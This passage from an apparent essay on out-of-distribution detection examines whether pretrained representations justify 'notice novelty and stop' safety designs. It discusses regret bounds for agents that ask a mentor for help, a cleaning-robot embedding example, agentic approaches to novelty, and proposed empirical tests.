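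The fur seals are a problem for the conceding reading. The best detector accepted nearly all of them as known, although its network had trained on labelled fur seals, so knowledge of the world may be necessary for detection but isn't sufficient. Brachman and Levesque's own distinction between possessing a vast number of facts and using them at the right moment helps explain this result. Levesque also says in TechTarget's *The need for common sense in AI systems* that what a system knows has to guide its behaviour.

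The skin lesion results are awkward for the view that broad representations answer the objection. A defender of that view can reply that a distance works when the representation encodes the right distinctions and should be expected to fail when it doesn't. This reply is consistent, but it doesn't help a designer much, because someone who doesn't know which novelties are coming can't check whether the representation encodes the distinctions that will matter. Li and colleagues found that even a very large DINOv2 network still lacked some of these distinctions, and that on hard tests networks gained new ones extremely slowly as they grew.

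The disagreement is partly about words. Both readings hold that a detector needs encoded distinctions, but they differ on whether to call this understanding. Settling the words would still leave open how far a representation's distinctions extend beyond its training data, and whether a detector that has no information about implications can be accurate enough to use. When novelty is rare, most alarms from such a detector are false, and the largest improvement in the earlier example came from using a language model to pick out the alarms that mattered. This favours the conceding reading for systems in which each stop is disruptive.

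### Does capability make stopping redundant or cheap?

If the pretraining that improves detection also improves everything else, a system may be able to handle most of the novelties it can detect. A model that can name a fur seal doesn't need to stop for one, because its designers can add "fur seal" to the list of classes. The system would then stop most reliably when it least needed to. No source seems to make this argument about novelty detection, but it follows from the view that broad representations concede the objection.

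An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs are novel, and that a detector catches 90 of them while rejecting 5% of the known inputs. It stops the system 585 times. If the system would mishandle every novel input, 90 of those stops prevent a mistake, or one in 6.5. Now suppose better pretraining lets the system handle 90 of the 100 novel inputs correctly. If the detector performs as before and catches nine of the ten that the system would still mishandle, only nine of its 585 stops prevent a mistake, or one in 65.

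The real figure could be worse. The novelties that a capable system still mishandles are probably the ones its representation doesn't distinguish from familiar things, and a detector that uses the same representation is likely to miss them too. A monitor with different pretraining might do better on these, which is another argument for keeping the monitor separate from the system.

Pretraining also makes each check faster, because the network that does the task has already computed an embedding and a simple detector adds a few milliseconds. But a needless stop is still just as disruptive for a driver who has to take over the car. Li and colleagues argue that when a change affects only appearance, such as noisier images or a different hospital's scanner, designers will often want a system to keep working correctly instead of raising an alarm.

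Stopping is still useful when a system can recognise trouble more easily than resolve it. This was true of Arora and colleagues' cautious mathematics model, which avoided most of its errors on problems it couldn't solve and lost few correct answers. The result shows that a system can learn to recognise many of its own failures before it learns to correct them, though it isn't direct evidence about novelty.

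### What guarantees for asking for help assume

Mathematical work on asking for help shows more exactly where knowledge enters. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that meets a series of situations x₁, …, x_T. In each one it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Let μ(x, y) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe after taking action y in situation x. The agent never observes this number. Its aim is to stay safe about as reliably as the mentor, whose policy is π. The shortfall, called regret, is

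$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu(x_t,\pi(x_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu(x_t,y_t)$$

Each product is the chance of getting through all T situations without a catastrophe. Most learning theory allows any number of mistakes as long as the average loss per step shrinks. Here the total extra risk must shrink towards zero, and so must the rate at which the agent asks for help.

Plaut and colleagues assume throughout that similar situations can share an action, which they call local generalization. For some constant L and every pair of situations x and x′,

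$$\big|\mu(x,\pi(x))-\mu(x,\pi(x'))\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

The left side is the loss from doing in x what the mentor would do in x′. The right side keeps this loss small whenever the two situations are close.

Even with this assumption, the goal is impossible in general. Plaut and colleagues divide the possible situations into many small sections and choose the right action in each section independently, so an agent that asks for help in one section learns nothing about the others. An agent that rarely asks has to guess in most sections. Local generalization keeps the risk from each wrong guess small, but over a long enough run these risks add up to near-certain catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

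The positive result also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn, in a precise technical sense. One version also requires the situations to come from distributions that are not too concentrated.

The algorithm keeps a weighted set of candidate policies and favours those that have agreed with the mentor. It queries the mentor occasionally at random, and also when the current situation is too far from every situation in which the mentor has approved the action the agent is about to take. The candidate policies limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits how much harm each mistake can do. Plaut and colleagues note that an out-of-distribution detection score could serve as this distance.

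They say that the agent doesn't need to know L or the embedding, because it is enough that some embedding satisfies local generalization. This is true of their algorithm, but the algorithm still needs distances measured in that embedding, which in practice would come from a network like the ones in the detection experiments. The guarantee therefore assumes that someone has already found a suitable measure of similarity.

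The bound on total regret also depends on the number of dimensions n in the embedding. Apart from constants and a logarithm, it shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)). Halving it takes about 32 times as many steps with two dimensions, and about 2¹⁰²⁵ times as many with the 512 dimensions of a ResNet-18. The theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing for a typical network, although this is a worst-case bound and real data that vary in fewer directions may be much easier.

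The mentor also has to be safe almost all the time and answer before the agent acts. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no sufficiently safe mentor exists for it.

### An example in which the measure fails

Suppose a cleaning robot represents each object on the floor by two numbers between 0 and 1, one for fluffiness and one for size. Its mentor has told it to vacuum a grey rug at (0.80, 0.40). The designers assume L = 2 and want no single mistake to add more than 0.05 to the risk of irreparable harm, so they have the robot ask about anything more than 0.025 from the nearest approved object.

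The robot then meets a sleeping cat at (0.82, 0.41). Its distance from the rug is

$$\sqrt{0.02^2+0.01^2}\approx 0.022$$

The robot vacuums the cat without asking the mentor. If this has an 80% chance of causing irreparable harm and the mentor would have safely gone around the cat, the added risk is 0.8. The designers expected at most 0.045 at that distance.

The assumption could still hold for this pair with L of about 36. But keeping the added risk below 0.05 would then require a threshold of 0.0014, and the robot would ask about almost every new rug. Changing the embedding has a different effect:

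| Numbers in the embedding | Object | Distance from the rug | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluffiness, size | Sleeping cat | 0.022 | Vacuums it |
| Fluffiness, size, warmth | Sleeping cat | 0.80 | Asks |
| Fluffiness, size, brightness | The same rug at dusk | 0.50 | Asks needlessly |

Warmth solves the problem because it separates objects that need different actions, whereas brightness creates a problem by separating situations that need the same action. Omitting warmth and including brightness correspond to the missing and irrelevant features that Li and colleagues found in real networks.

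A designer who thought of adding warmth would already have had something like a cat in mind. A broad representation might include such a cue without anyone planning for it, which is the main appeal of the view that broad representations answer the objection. But it would probably include brightness as well. The robot would then need a way to distinguish a difference in warmth, which calls for a new action, from a difference in brightness, which doesn't, and that depends partly on knowledge of the task.

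### Inputs that no set of parameters can handle

Some researchers think that neither a better representation nor a stop rule is enough. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, argue that certain inputs defeat every method that only adjusts a model's parameters. For a model f with a set Θ of parameter settings that engineers could practically reach, they define the inputs it can handle within an error tolerance ε as

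$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon(\Theta)=\{x:\ \text{some }\theta'\in\Theta\text{ gives expected error}\le\varepsilon\text{ on }x\}$$

They call the edge of this set the parameter coverage ceiling, and they think two kinds of input lie beyond it. Some need information that is neither in the model nor in the data available when it runs, such as a private document or an event after training. Others need exact computation that a network can't carry out reliably, such as multiplying very long numbers.

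The argument about missing information is convincing, but it is nearly true by definition. Wang and colleagues describe the proposition that outside resources extend a system's reach as "tautological by design", and they only sketch the argument that inputs beyond the ceiling exist. The argument about computation is less certain because it depends on what counts as a practical parameter setting.

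The proposed remedy is an agent that diagnoses whether and how an input is unfamiliar, chooses among several responses, can use something outside the model, and checks the result, starting again if the check fails. The possible responses include abstaining, handing over to a person, searching for information, using a calculator and splitting a problem into parts. A system that looks up documents for every question doesn't qualify, because it never decides whether looking them up is the right response.

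"Notice novelty and stop" is then the simplest version of a larger design that also depends on detecting novelty. Wang and colleagues answer the objection that such agents are too slow by saying that the model can process familiar inputs quickly and start the full procedure only when the agent flags something unusual. An unfamiliar input that seems familiar would therefore skip the search, the tools and the final check. Wang and colleagues put better diagnosis first on their research agenda and say that it becomes harder when nobody outside a company knows what data a model was trained on.

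The ceiling concerns giving the right answer, which can be harder than detecting that one doesn't have it. A model's training data can't include the result of an election held after training, but the model can use the date to flag that the result is missing. Such cases support the answering reading. In other cases, detection also requires outside evidence. A medicine that its maker recalled yesterday looks the same as it did last week, so a detector that compares images or embeddings can't detect the recall. Only a system that checks for recalls would find the problem, and something would have to trigger the check. Wang and colleagues don't discuss this kind of case, but it strengthens their argument for agents that gather evidence.

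Wang and colleagues' final check lets an agent verify an answer before sending it or a plan before carrying it out, but checking afterwards can't undo permanent harm. They concede that searches can return the wrong document, tools can fail and errors can build up over several steps. They reply that people can inspect these failures more easily than a confident wrong answer from a single model. That is an advantage in a hospital with time to review a diagnosis, but less of one in a moving car, where there is little time for review.

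### Observations that would favour each reading

The readings predict different results at the limits of a model's knowledge. No published study seems to have run any of these proposed tests in full.

| Test | Result that favours "answered" | Result that favours "conceded" |
|---|---|---|
| Compare products released before and after pretraining ended | The detector misses both about equally often | The detector misses the later products more often |
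| Remove a class and all its relatives from pretraining | The miss rate hardly changes | The miss rate rises with each group of relatives removed |
| Ask a model that shares the detector's encoder to describe what it caught | The detector catches many things the model can't describe | The detector catches little that the model can't describe |
| Run a distance-based detector for months in a real system | Most of its stops are useful | Few of its stops are useful until another model judges the alarms |

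The comparison of products would be the easiest to run on existing models, because it needs no new pretraining. It would also address the strongest doubt about current benchmarks, that the model may have seen the "novel" classes before. The researchers would have to photograph both groups with the same camera in the same places, so that the detector couldn't succeed by recognising newer photographs. They would also have to match the groups for how closely each product resembles the known ones, because a new kettle that looks like other kettles may be easy to miss whatever the model learned in pretraining.
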